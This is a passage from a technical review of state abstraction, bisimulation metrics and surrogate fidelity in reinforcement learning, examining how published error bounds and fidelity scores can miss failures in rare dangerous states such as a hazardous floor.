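$$L_R=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\xi}\,\bigl|R(s,a)-\hat R(\phi(s),a)\bigr|,\qquad L_P=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\xi}\,TV\bigl(\phi T(\cdot\mid s,a),\,\hat T(\cdot\mid \phi(s),a)\bigr).$$

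These losses are local, meaning they average over visited states instead of taking the maximum over all states. The definition assumes that the environment restarts after each episode. Without restarts, the robot would stay in an end state forever, so the long-run share of time it spends on each floor would be zero and the floors would not affect the losses.

Estimating the transition loss doesn't require the true transition probabilities. At each step of a run, we look up the probability that the model gave to the abstract state that actually came next, subtract it from 1, and average the results. After

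$$N\ge\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^{2}}$$

steps of the distilled policy, this average is within ε of its long-run value with probability at least 1 − δ. The 2021 experiments used ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, which takes about 33,400 steps. A state that the policy visits once in 10,000 steps would appear in that sample about three times.

The long-run value of this average is an upper limit on the transition loss and can be well above it, because the average counts randomness as error. Suppose a model gives floor B its own group and correctly predicts a 10% chance of a crash. The robot reaches the goal in 90% of attempts, each counted as an error of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and crashes in the other 10%, each counted as an error of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The average is 0.18, although the model's true loss on floor B is zero.

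### The average bound and the inverse-visitation factor

The guarantees concern a distance d, between 0 and 1, from a state to its abstraction. When the distilled policy acts in both the original model and the small one, each discounted property in a logic about labels, such as the discounted probability of reaching an unsafe state, has a value at the state and a value at its abstraction. The distance is the largest difference between these two values over all such properties.

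On average over visits, the distance is small when the transition loss is small:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\xi}\,d(s,\phi(s))\le\frac{\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

The proof follows the worst-case proof but replaces the largest gap with the average error E. If we draw a state from the policy's long-run distribution over states and let the policy take one step, the next state has the same distribution. The average error is therefore the same at both steps, which gives E ≤ γL_P + γE. The argument fails if the distribution of visited states changes, because the average error one step later may then be larger than the average over the states on which the losses were measured.

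To get from the average to a single state, Delgrange and colleagues use the fact that no error is negative. The average is a sum of terms ξ(s)·d(s, φ(s)), so no single term can exceed the total, and the error in state s is at most the average divided by ξ(s). If the encoder merges two states s₁ and s₂, each is within its own limit of the same abstract state, so the limits add up:

$$d(s_1,s_2)\le\frac{\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{1}{\xi(s_1)}+\frac{1}{\xi(s_2)}\right).$$

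With a transition loss of 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the average distance is at most 0.99 × 0.001/0.01 = 0.099, which is a useful guarantee. But if the policy visits each of two merged states once in 10,000 steps, the factor in brackets is 20,000 and the bound on the distance between them is 1,980. Since that distance can't exceed 1, the bound doesn't constrain it. A state with 0.01% of the visits adds at most 0.0001 to the average, even if the abstraction is completely wrong there.

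The robot's merged model has almost exactly this loss. If the robot always goes and every episode restarts on a new floor, half of all steps start on a floor and half in an end state. The model predicts a crash probability of 0.001 on every floor, which is off by 0.099 on B and by 0.001 on A and C, so the transition loss averaged over all steps is 0.00099. The average bound is 0.098. The merged floors A and B take up 49% and 0.5% of the steps, and the bound for them is about 19.8, while the true difference in their discounted crash probability is 0.099.

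The bound on two such rare states would fall below 1 only if the transition loss were under 0.0000005. By the formula above, estimating the loss that accurately would take about 13 trillion steps.

The problem is worse in continuous environments, where any single state can have probability zero, which leaves the inverse of its probability undefined, as Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) note in *Deep SPI*. They instead prove that merged states have similar values except in a small share of visits. The average bound implies something similar about distances. If the average distance is at most 0.099, then at most 19.8% of visits can be to states where the distance exceeds 0.5, but those states could include all the rare ones.

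### What the published losses imply

Delgrange and colleagues tested the 2023 method on five standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), swinging up a two-part arm (Acrobot), landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and swinging up a pendulum (Pendulum). They trained a network for each task, distilled it, and computed a discounted failure value in the small model. Failure means an unsafe position or angle in CartPole and LunarLander, not reaching the goal in MountainCar and Acrobot, and not reaching and staying in a safe region in Pendulum.

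The table gives their results for γ = 0.99. The average bound column is not in their paper; it is each published transition loss multiplied by γ/(1 − γ) = 99. The last column is the difference between the distilled policy's return in the original environment and the return computed in the model.

| Task | Abstract states | Transition loss | Average bound | Failure value | Difference in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
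| CartPole | 512 | 0.3996 | 39.6 | 0.032 | 3.71 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.382 | 37.8 | 0 | 2.84 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.649 | 64.3 | 0.002 | 2.22 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.131 | 13.0 | 0.070 | 0.04 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.540 | 53.4 | 0.035 | 4.33 |

The distance can't exceed 1, so the formal guarantee rules nothing out in any of the five tasks, even for average states. The transition loss would have to be below about 0.0101 for the guarantee to rule anything out, and LunarLander's is 13 times that. Even a measured loss of zero would barely help at the accuracy of the 2021 experiments, because the loss is multiplied by 99, which turns an uncertainty of 0.01 into 0.99.

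The 2021 paper reports transition losses between 1/5 and 3/5 for most models and describes these values as upper bounds on the expected distance. But the paper's formula multiplies the loss by γ/(1 − γ) to get the bound, so the bound is larger than the loss whenever γ is above 0.5.

The models may still be good when the bound is empty. The published losses are upper estimates that count randomness as error, and Delgrange and colleagues say the true losses will often be lower. The returns also agree fairly well. The method assumes rewards scaled to lie between −1/2 and 1/2, so discounted returns can range from −50 to 50. The largest difference in the table is about 4% of that range. When run in the original environments, the distilled policies matched and sometimes beat the original networks' returns.

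This is good evidence about ordinary runs but weak evidence about rare failures. Each return in the comparison with the original networks is an average over 30 episodes. If a policy fails in 1% of episodes, there is a 74% chance that 30 episodes contain no failure.

The failure values are also discounted, so late failures count for less. At γ = 0.99, a failure at step 200 counts as 0.13 of a failure. CartPole's value of 0.032 could therefore mean a 3% chance of failing almost immediately or a 24% chance of failing at step 200.

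Delgrange and colleagues argue for the method on grounds that don't require the bound to be below 1. Other ways to verify neural policies usually require a known model of the environment, whereas theirs needs only a simulator and works with any trained policy. It also gives the user a model in which to check many properties, including ones nobody had in mind during training. The losses can be measured and the bounds shrink with them, so training has a target and users can compare abstractions. Delgrange and colleagues add that distillation can remove some of the original policy's fragility, because the distilled policy acts the same way in all the states it merges, and that a failed distillation suggests the original policy was not robust. These are good reasons to use the method for building and exploring models, but an overseer who needs a numerical limit on the crash probability can't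 get one from the published losses.

### Why the guarantee covers only the distilled policy

Both versions of the method guarantee only the behavior of the distilled policy. One reason is that a verifier has to run the policy inside the small model, where each state is only a string of bits. The distilled policy can choose an action from those bits, but the original network needs the full state, which the model doesn't contain. During training, the original can act in the model only because it is also running in the real environment, and each of its actions is translated for the model. A verifier can't compute long-run probabilities from a model that depends on that parallel run.

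The losses also depend on which policy's visits they are averaged over. The average over states the original policy visits could be small even if the distilled policy often visits other states, where the model is poor. Delgrange and colleagues therefore say that losses measured on the original policy's visits are not sufficient for the bounds, and they estimate the final losses from runs of the distilled policy.

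The two policies can also differ because the distilled one must treat merged states alike. If the encoder merges all three floors, a distilled policy that always goes has a crash probability of 0.1 on B, while an original that stops there never crashes. The original could just as easily go on B while the distilled policy stops everywhere. Similar returns wouldn't show which case applies, because B makes up only 1% of the floors.

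The method suits overseers who deploy the distilled policy itself. Conclusions about the original policy would need an extra term for disagreements between the two policies, like the one in the drone experiment, and neither bound contains such a term.

Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, do without a separate original policy. They learn the encoder, the small model and a policy over abstract states together, so the policy they analyze is the one that acts. They used this method to steer an agent through a grid of rooms with moving adversaries. Each policy learned to leave a room through one of the four exits, and a planner used the small models to choose an exit in each room.

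They also bound the error from the starting state, which is often what an overseer wants to know. If ξ(reset) is the share of steps spent in the reset state that separates episodes, the difference between the true and the computed value is at most

$$\frac{L_P}{\xi(\text{reset})\,(1-\gamma)}.$$

The inverse-visitation factor applies here too, and for a state that occurs once per episode it equals the average episode length. With a loss of 0.001, γ = 0.99 and episodes of 50 steps, the bound is 5. The reported losses for the four policies are between 0.48 and 0.78.

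The model's predictions of discounted success were too high in all five settings that Delgrange and colleagues list, although they describe the observed values as close to the predicted ones. In a 3 × 3 grid of rooms, the model predicted 0.138 for an agent with one life, against an observed 0.075, and 0.434 for an agent with three lives, against 0.010. In a 7 × 7 grid, the prediction was about 760 times the observed value. Part of the gap may come from timing, since the agent with three lives reached its target in 70% of runs, but a success after 400 steps counts as only 0.018.

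### When the visits change

The agent trained in each room from entry points chosen uniformly at random, but when the policies are combined in the full grid, the planner chooses which rooms the agent enters and from which side. Delgrange and colleagues warn that in the worst case the training losses and those in the full grid "might be completely unrelated". A small change in entry points can change which states the agent reaches later, and this happens every time it enters a room.

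They do prove a bound that still holds after the change, provided that training covers every state in which the agent can enter. The bound multiplies the training losses by κ, which is the largest ratio between the old and new probabilities of any entry state, raised to the power of the number of states. If one entry state becomes 10% more likely and there are 100 states, κ is 1.1^100, or about 13,800. The theorem therefore gives a finite guarantee, but one far too weak to use for any realistic number of states.

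The limits on changing the policy are just as strict. In the 2025 work, Delgrange and colleagues bound the error in expected return for a new policy, using only losses measured under the old one. The bound holds only if no action becomes more than 1/γ times as likely as before in any state. At γ = 0.99, an action's probability can rise by only about 1% of its old value, for example from 10% to 10.1%. An action the old policy never took in a given state must keep a probability of zero there.

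Their example shows why larger changes are dangerous. One action leads to a region where every reward is negative, and the agent almost never takes it. Because the region is so rare in the data, even a large error there barely raises the losses. The model predicts a reward of 20, so a planner that uses the model chooses the action every time.

Merging a rare state with a common one can do similar damage. Suppose an agent usually reaches state 2 but reaches state 3 with a small probability p. Under the old policy both states have nearly the same value, so the encoder merges them. The agent then discovers an action that gives a reward of 2 in state 2, without noticing that it gives −2/p in state 3. If it adopts the action for the merged state, its expected return is 2(1 − p) − 2 = −2p, which is worse than before. Delgrange and colleagues built a small maze with this structure. PPO, a standard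 training algorithm, merged the two critical cells and earned about 4.8. Their own algorithm, which penalizes the local losses and limits each policy change, kept the cells separate and earned about 8.

The maze shows that training can preserve a distinction that depends on a rare state. But the penalty in the maze grows as the bad branch gets rarer, so the branch always has a large effect on the average return. A crash with a fixed penalty would affect the average less as it became rarer, so keeping its state separate would improve the return less.

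*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) calls current estimates of abstraction error "conservative and often static", because they assume that the data distribution stays fixed or that the agent has explored everything. The paper describes a delivery agent that trains in the main corridor of a warehouse and later chooses a shortcut it has rarely visited. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts the agent has never encountered drive through it. Delgrange proposes that agents estimate the error separately for different regions and update the estimates as data arrive. Until then, the verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. Counting visits might be enough to flag the shortcut before the agent enters it, but certifying it as safe would still require data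 from the shortcut.

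## Can a neural network learn an abstraction that holds in unseen states?

Delgrange and colleagues' encoder outputs bit strings because a verifier needs a finite list of states. Researchers who want a better policy rather than a proof usually let the encoder output a list of real numbers, called a latent state, so that similar situations can lie close together. Such an encoder outputs a latent state for any input, including camera images from places the agent has never been. Whether that latent state is useful depends on which differences the encoder learned to preserve.

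### Training distances to match behavior

*DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) trains an encoder together with a small model that predicts the reward and the distribution of the next latent state. The two prediction errors are closely related to Delgrange and colleagues' reward and transition losses. The paper proves that minimizing them gives a good representation of the original states and a good model of the environment. Adding the two losses to a standard agent greatly improved its scores on Atari games.

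Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, point out that DeepMDP also had to reconstruct the image to work on Atari, which gives the encoder a reason to keep irrelevant details such as clouds. They dropped the reconstruction and trained the distances between latent states directly. Their method, deep bisimulation for control (DBC), draws two recorded steps i and j, encodes their states as z_i and z_j, and minimizes

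$$J(\phi)=\Bigl(\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert_1-|r_i-r_j|-\gamma\,W_2\bigl(\hat P(\cdot\mid z_i,a_i),\hat P(\cdot\mid z_j,a_j)\bigr)\Bigr)^2.$$

The first term is the distance between the two latent states. The other two form its target, which is the difference in reward plus the discounted distance between the predicted next latent states, as in the on-policy version of the bisimulation metric. Suppose the rewards are 0.9 and 0.4 and the predictions are 0.2 apart. At γ = 0.99, the target is 0.5 + 0.198 = 0.698. If the latent states are 0.3 apart, the update moves them further apart. The prediction network P̂ outputs a bell curve because the 2-Wasserstein distance W₂, the root of an average squared distance, has a simple formula for such curves. The policy learns at the same time and uses the latent state to choose actions.

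Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on simulated robots that learned from camera images. With plain backgrounds, a method that reconstructs the images generally did best. When natural videos played behind the robot, DBC did substantially better than the other methods. An encoder trained with simple moving distractors also worked when natural videos replaced them.

DBC also drove on a simulated highway with 20 other vehicles, averaging 179 meters compared with 107 for DeepMDP. Its crash intensity was higher, at 2,673 against 1,958, perhaps partly because it drove farther. The reward also gives collisions little weight, adding 1 per meter of progress and subtracting 0.0001 per newton-second of impact. An impact of 2,673 newton-seconds therefore cancels the reward for about 27 centimeters of progress. A violent crash also stops the car and prevents it from earning more reward, but a glancing one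 would add little distance between two latent states.

In theory, the latent state contains everything that causally affects the reward, now or later, and nothing else. Zhang and colleagues found that an encoder trained on walking also worked for standing and running. They expect it to fail for picking up objects, because objects don't affect a walking reward. The encoder may also drop information needed to predict safety problems. For example, if motor temperature has no effect on walking speed, an overseer may be unable to predict overheating from the latent state.

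### Collapse and explosion

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, found two ways in which this training can fail. The first occurs when rewards are sparse. Let D be the largest on-policy distance between any two states, and Δr the largest difference in their expected immediate rewards under the current policy. The distance between two next-state distributions can't exceed D, so

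$$D\le \Delta r+\gamma D,\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad D\le\frac{\Delta r}{1-\gamma}.$$

If an agent has not yet found any reward, Δr = 0 for every pair of states, so D is 0 as well. Mapping every state to the same latent point is then the exact solution in any environment. The policy reads only the latent state, so it can no longer tell states apart and may never find the reward that would separate them. Bisimulation for all actions avoids this problem in principle, because it also compares the rewards of actions the policy never takes.

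The second failure comes from learned dynamics. Suppose the prediction network always predicts next latent states that are 10% further apart than the current ones. At γ = 0.99, the target distance is then at least 1.089 times the current distance, and each update raises the next target, so the distances grow without limit. This cannot happen under the true dynamics, where no bisimulation distance can exceed the range of rewards divided by 1 − γ. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong therefore confine the latent states and the predictions to a ball whose diameter is this bound.

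To counter collapse, they add an intrinsic reward for reaching states that the prediction network got wrong, which encourages exploration. They also train the latent states so that the action taken between two consecutive states can be inferred from them. In a version of CartPole that gives a reward only within 1% of the usual range of pole angles, DBC's distances exploded and it failed, while the size limit alone was enough to solve the task. In Mountain Car with random numbers added to the observations, agents needed both the size limit and the intrinsic reward.

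### Does a rare safety label cause the same collapse?

An overseer could train an encoder for safety by replacing the reward in DBC's loss with a label that is 1 in the crash state and 0 elsewhere. If the recorded runs contain no crashes, every label difference is 0 and the collapsed encoder is again the exact solution. This problem is more persistent than with rewards, because an agent that searches for reward finds more of it as it improves, while a policy that learns to avoid crashes provides fewer examples of them.

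If crashes are rare but do occur, the exact metric separates dangerous states from safe ones. Suppose the robot always goes and an episode ends when it reaches the goal or crashes, so those two end states are at distance 1. The ordinary Wasserstein distance between the outcomes on floors B and C is then 0.1, which is B's crash probability, but W₂ is √0.1, or about 0.32. Zhang and colleagues chose W₂ for its convenient formula, but here it also gives the rare crash more weight. Kemertas and Jepson (2022), in *Trusted Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics*, prove that a metric built on W₂ exists and never gives smaller distances than one built on the ordinary Wasserstein distance.

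The trained encoder may still merge the floors, because the loss is an average over sampled pairs and only about 2% of pairs of floors contain exactly one B. An encoder that separates goal from crash but maps all three floors to one point has an average loss of about 0.002 over all pairs of floors. If B made up 0.01% of the floors, that loss would be 0.00002, and a slight inaccuracy on common states would add more to the loss than merging the floors.

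The remedies for sparse rewards don't carry over well. An intrinsic reward for unfamiliar states would produce more crashes to learn from, which is acceptable only in a simulator. An encoder trained to predict the action can ignore the floor type, because the end state already shows whether the robot went or stopped. Copying the crash label into the latent state, as Delgrange and colleagues do, keeps the crash state separate, but the encoder must still learn that B leads there. Sampling more pairs from just before recorded crashes would help with that, if any crashes were recorded. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong studied rewards rather than safety labels, but they warn that discarding seemingly irrelevant information could lead to "unsafe decisions in unseen scenarios".

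### Learning the relation itself

Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, avoid distances and aim for a bisimulation relation directly. Their method, VIBES, trains two networks to predict the next latent state. One sees only the current latent state and action, while the other, the adversary, sees the agent's whole history of observations and actions. The encoder and the first network maximize

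$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t\Bigl[\log\hat p(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1})-\log\hat p_{\text{adv}}(z_t\mid\text{history})+\log\hat p(r_t\mid z_t,a_t)\Bigr].$$

If the latent state lacks something that helps to predict its successor, the adversary predicts better and the sum of the first two terms is negative on average. That sum averages zero only when the history does not improve the prediction. The third term favors accurate reward prediction.

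Freed and colleagues prove that the best encoder groups histories into a bisimulation if some encoder and model can make both predictions exact and the training data covers all histories and actions. Off the training distribution, the coverage condition fails by definition. Exact prediction is also impossible with their own encoder, which adds noise to limit how much information the latent state can hold. For that encoder, they prove that the objective measures how much predictive information is missing, averaged over the training data, but they do not use it to bound the lost value.

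The experiments used six simulated tasks with video backgrounds, changing colors and moving cameras, and tested agents on videos held out from training. VIBES averaged 701, compared with 599 for the next best method, 277 for DreamerV3 (which reconstructs images) and 68 for DBC. Without the adversary, VIBES scored 606, so other parts of the design account for much of its advantage.

Only VIBES and its version without the adversary solved a task in which an arm has to reach a randomly placed target. Freed and colleagues suspect that many other methods focus on what the agent controls, which doesn't include the target's position. If so, those methods would have the same weakness with hazards such as floor B, which the robot can't influence either.

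They also checked what the encoder had discarded, using a robot arm in front of 88 indoor scenes. In the cube-lifting task, 8% of a latent state's nearest neighbors came from the same scene, compared with 41% for DreamerV3 and about 1% expected by chance. This is good evidence that the encoder can handle new images of familiar arm positions, but it doesn't show how the encoder would handle arm positions or hazards absent from training. Freed and colleagues add that the encoder has to be retrained when the reward changes, because information discarded for one task may be essential for another.

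### Bisimulation over skills

An agent that plans in longer stretches can discard even more information. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (Huang, Freed and Choset, 2026) defines bisimulation over skills, behaviors that last several steps, such as driving to the next intersection. Two histories may share a group if the same skills are available after both and each skill has the same expected total reward and the same discounted probability of ending in each group. The paper proves that chaining skills into longer ones never requires a finer grouping and can allow a coarser one.

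They trained models with skills of 5 to 20 steps for a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, and limited how many bits each abstract state could carry. With 20-step skills and 56 bits, a separate network could recover 98% of the variation in the robot's position from the abstract state. With 5-step skills and 121 bits, it recovered 90%. The longer skills kept position, heading and uprightness but dropped much of the information about joint angles and velocities. On six navigation and manipulation tasks, the method succeeded 60% of the time on average, ranking second to a method that learns a value function, which succeeded 71% of the time.

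The missing information matters to an overseer if something goes wrong during a skill. Suppose a robot has a 20-step skill for crossing a room from either of two doors, and the path from one door runs over a weak floor panel. If the robot usually gets across, and both paths end in the same place with the same reward, the definition allows the two starting points to share a group even if walking on the panel is unsafe. A flag that stays on once the robot has entered an unsafe state would fix this, because it would still be visible when the skill ends. Interrupting the skill halfway is a harder problem, because joint velocities may determine whether the robot falls when it stops.

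### Abstractions weighted by visits

Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that small abstractions are what allow an agent to handle problems larger than those it trained on. An agent can reuse what it learned in new states only if the abstraction sorts them into familiar groups. To permit such small abstractions, they weight the errors by a policy's discounted visits:

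$$\sum_{s,a}d^{\pi}(s,a)\,\bigl|R(s,a)-\hat R(\phi(s),a)\bigr|\le\varepsilon_r,\qquad \sum_{s,a}d^{\pi}(s,a)\sum_g\bigl|T(g\mid s,a)-\hat T(g\mid\phi(s),a)\bigr|\le\varepsilon_p.$$

Their example is a long chain of positions with a reward at the left end. Suppose the reward is at position 0 and the agent starts at position 50 and always moves left. Position 0 is one group and the other positions are another. Ignoring discounting, the agent visits each of positions 1 to 50 once, so the small model gives a move to the left a 1 in 50 chance of reaching the reward. The transition error is 1.96 at position 1, where the true probability is 1, and 0.04 at each of the other 49 positions. A worst-case condition would have to allow an error of 1.96, almost the maximum of 2, but the average error is only 0.078. The small model correctly predicts an average journey of 50 steps, but it also gives a 40%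 chance of arriving within 25 steps, when the agent always needs 50.

If the policy always moves right, it never receives a reward and never moves left, so a single abstract state can represent the whole chain with zero error. Mustakim and Lehnert note that this collapse happens only because of the choice of policy.

If position 0 is a drop instead of a reward, and further training makes the policy turn left, the agent is certain to reach the drop, but the model doesn't contain one. A safety label would keep position 0 in its own group, but it wouldn't fix the model, because the old policy never moved left. That action therefore has zero weight everywhere, and the definition allows any prediction for it, including that moving left is safe. The model also doesn't track the agent's position, so the overseer can't tell how many steps remain to intervene.

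Small policy changes do less damage in theory. Kemertas and Jepson bound how far on-policy bisimulation distances can move when the policy changes. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the distances can move by at most 20,000 times the largest total variation distance between the old and new action probabilities in any state. Since no distance can exceed 100, the bound is informative only if that change is below 0.005, and switching from always choosing right to always choosing left is a change of 1.

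Abstraction can help a policy transfer to unseen states, at least in small examples. In one, an agent on a grid observes only whether each move brought it closer to the goal or further away. Mustakim and Lehnert computed a policy from starting points within three steps of the goal and tested it from 50 steps away. It did best when its abstract state was the last four moves and observations. Shorter histories gave too little information about direction, and longer ones contained sequences that had not occurred in training.

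In the other example, a sign at the start shows whether the goal is to the left or right, and three abstract states are enough for an agent to find the goal from any distance. An agent that sees only one of the two signs in training fails when it meets the other.

The agent can cover longer distances because the abstraction drops the agent's position. If the longer route had a hole in it, the same abstraction would lead the agent into it. Mustakim and Lehnert's bound on lost reward accounts for this, because it weights the abstraction's errors by how often the agent visits each state in the test environment. But the overseer would need to know about the hole to calculate the bound. Mustakim and Lehnert also chose both abstractions by hand and leave learning them to future work.

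### Training in several environments

An encoder trained on data from a single environment can't always distinguish a lasting regularity from a coincidence. The main attempt to solve this problem uses data from several environments. In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, Zhang and colleagues look for variables that predict rewards and next states equally well in all of them. They assume that the environments share hidden states and dynamics, that each observation reveals the hidden state, and that each environment alters a single variable. They also assume that, given the current observation, the variables in the next one are independent of each other.

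When the variables are known and their relationships are linear, the algorithm finds the variables that cause the reward, then the causes of those variables, and so on until it finds no new ones. The computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. In a test with three variables, the third was a noisy copy of the second's previous value. After training in three environments, the algorithm kept only the first two variables, and its predictions remained correct when new environments set the third to unfamiliar values. An ordinary regression on all three variables gave errors that could grow without limit.

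For images, Zhang and colleagues train a classifier to predict the environment from the latent state, and train the encoder to make that prediction as uncertain as possible. After training on two background colors, their model made smaller errors on new colors than a model trained on a single environment or one trained on pooled data without the classifier. When they changed the camera angle in an imitation task, their model's errors still grew, but more slowly than those of the alternatives.

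Their bound for a new environment adds a term to the training error that is proportional to the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions of abstract states. The guarantee therefore weakens when hidden states that were rare in training become common, even if every image looks familiar. It also assumes that the model's average prediction error is limited from every state, but training data can't establish this for states it doesn't contain.

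The classifier could even cause the encoder to discard information about a hazard. Suppose one training building has floors of type B and the other has none. Seeing floor B then reveals which building the robot is in, so training against the classifier pushes the encoder to discard the floor type. The reward-prediction loss pushes the encoder to keep it, but only weakly if crashes on B are rare. Zhang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that whatever differs between environments doesn't affect the reward. An overseer would already have to know that B is dangerous to check that assumption for floor B.

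## How can high test fidelity hide divergence in rare states, and how can it be found?

An overseer who suspects that a surrogate fails to distinguish floor B from the other floors will usually compare it with the original network on a sample of states. This comparison gives good evidence about common states but almost none about rare ones.

### What a fidelity score can rule out

Suppose a tester draws 10,000 states independently and the surrogate matches the network in all of them. If the true disagreement rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is at most 0.0003. If all n sampled states match, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n.

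A disagreement rate of 0.0003 still allows 300 disagreements in a million decisions, or 300,000 in a billion. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same calculation to estimate how often a deployed language model will fail, multiplying a measured failure rate by the expected number of queries. The paper calls this a first-order approximation because it assumes independent events under fixed conditions.

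The limit applies only to total disagreement, which could all fall in one kind of state. The table assumes a surrogate that is always wrong in one region and always right elsewhere.

| Region's share of states | Chance that 10,000 random states include none of it | Overall fidelity | Random states needed to expect 300 from the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00005 | 99.9% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 | 99.99% | 3 million |
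| 1 in 100,000 | 0.90 | 99.999% | 30 million |
| 1 in a million | 0.99 | 99.9999% | 300 million |

A region that makes up one state in 100,000 is missing from the test with probability 0.90. If the two policies disagree throughout that region and nowhere else, even a perfect measurement of overall fidelity would give 99.999%. If the region grew to one state in ten after deployment, fidelity would drop to 90%, although neither policy had changed.

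A score below 100% leaves even more room. Overall fidelity F is the average of the regions' fidelities, weighted by their shares, so a region with share w must have a fidelity of at least

$$1-\frac{1-F}{w}.$$

Farooq and Iqbal's decision trees have an F of 0.979, so this limit is zero or lower for every region that makes up 2.1% of the states or less. The robot's floor B is such a region. If a network stops on B and goes on A and C, a surrogate that always goes has 99% fidelity but is wrong on every B floor.

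All these figures assume independent test states. States from the same run resemble each other, so they can contain less information than the same number of independent states. If a rare situation such as a blocked door lasts for a whole run, 10,000 states from 50 runs give the tester only 50 chances to see it.

### From single decisions to whole runs

Many safety questions concern runs of hundreds or thousands of steps. If a surrogate agrees with the network on 99.9% of steps and the disagreements are independent, the chance of 1,000 steps without a disagreement is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. Raising that chance to 95% would require a disagreement rate of about 0.00005 per step. A tester would need about 58,000 consecutive matches to confirm a rate that low.

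A surrogate's errors may well not be independent. In runs of 1,000 steps, 99.9% agreement means an average of one disagreement per run. If disagreements come in clusters of ten, 90% of runs contain none. If every run passes through exactly one difficult state and the surrogate errs there, every run contains one. The fidelity score is the same in both cases, so a tester who cares about whole runs should compare whole runs, for instance by counting the steps before the first disagreement.

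After that first disagreement, a running surrogate may enter states that the test never sampled. If it never recovers, which is Ross and colleagues' worst case, an error rate ε of 0.1% in familiar states leads to about 368 wrong choices in 1,000 steps on average, instead of one. In their analysis, errors grow quadratically with run length T because an error at step t can spoil all the remaining T − t steps. Adding up ε(T − t) over the run gives about εT²/2.

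Whether errors compound depends on how the overseer uses the surrogate. If the overseer only consults the surrogate in states the network reaches, a wrong prediction has no effect on the next state. If the overseer runs the surrogate in a simulator to forecast what the network will do, or deploys the surrogate in the network's place, each error can lead to others. For these last two uses, the overseer also needs a fidelity score measured in the states the surrogate itself reaches. Ross and colleagues' training method collects such states by running the imitator and asking the expert what it would do in each. A tester can query the network in the same way, even without retraining the surrogate.

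### Matching a network's outputs but not its accuracy

Fidelity can also mislead an overseer who uses a surrogate to judge how good the network is. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained small networks to predict a number and then fitted a linear surrogate to each network's predictions. Fidelity here is the share of the variation in the network's output f that the surrogate g reproduces:

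$$\lambda=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x)-g(x))^2\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}.$$

On medical insurance cost data, the surrogate's fidelity to the network was 0.92. The network scored 0.87 on the same measure against the actual costs, and the surrogate scored only 0.67. Eshbaugh also fitted a linear model directly to the costs, and it scored 0.78, so training the linear surrogate on the network's outputs made it less accurate than training on the costs would have.

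These numbers are compatible because the two errors can add up. The network fails to explain 13% of the variation in costs, and the surrogate fails to explain 8% of the variation in the network's output. If costs and outputs vary by the same amount, then based on these figures alone, the surrogate could score anywhere from 0.59, when the errors point in the same direction, to 0.99, when they nearly cancel. Eshbaugh concludes that the surrogate missed the part of the network's behavior that made the network better than a linear model.

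In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained on California housing data from the middle 80% of the income distribution and tested on the lowest and highest 10%. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both the middle and the top group, but the network's typical error grew from 0.52 in the middle to 0.93 at the top. As a result, the surrogate's error was 0.20 larger than the network's in the middle but 0.09 smaller at the top. An overseer who watched only fidelity would not have noticed that the network had become much less accurate.

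At the bottom of the income distribution, fidelity fell to 0.29, which Eshbaugh attributes to the network's strongly nonlinear behavior. Part of the drop may come from the fidelity measure, λ, because it also falls when the network's outputs vary little within a region. Consistent with this, the gap between the surrogate's error and the network's lower error was smaller at the bottom of the distribution than in the middle.

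The study covers only linear surrogates and three regression tasks, one of them synthetic. Its main point matters to an overseer who treats a surrogate's performance as evidence of the network's competence. It matters less to one who only wants to predict what the network will do, because a surrogate used for that purpose should reproduce the network's mistakes.

### Separate scores for dangerous states

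The most direct remedy for a misleading average is to measure fidelity separately in each group of states, or stratum, that matters for safety. If the surrogate matches the network in all 300 states tested from one stratum, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1% on the disagreement rate there, however rare the stratum is in ordinary runs.

The published figures for the drones show why an overseer needs these separate scores. A 2.1% disagreement rate over 20,000 test pairs is about 420 disagreements, and if 7% of those were within two cells of another drone, that is about 29. Fidelity in states that close to another drone was then 99.3% if the test set had 4,000 such states, but about 93% if it had only 400. The 7% share is reassuring only in the first case.

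*Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways in which a model can fit pooled data well and still misrepresent the groups within it. For example, the largest group can dominate the fit, or a trend in the pooled data can be the reverse of the trend within each group. A similar reversal can occur when people compare fidelity scores from different tests. Suppose one surrogate matches the network in 99% of common states and 80% of dangerous ones, while another matches it in 98% and 60%. If testers measure the first on an even mix of the two kinds of state and the second on a mix with 1% dangerous states, the first scores 89.5% and the second 97.6%, although the first is better on both kinds.

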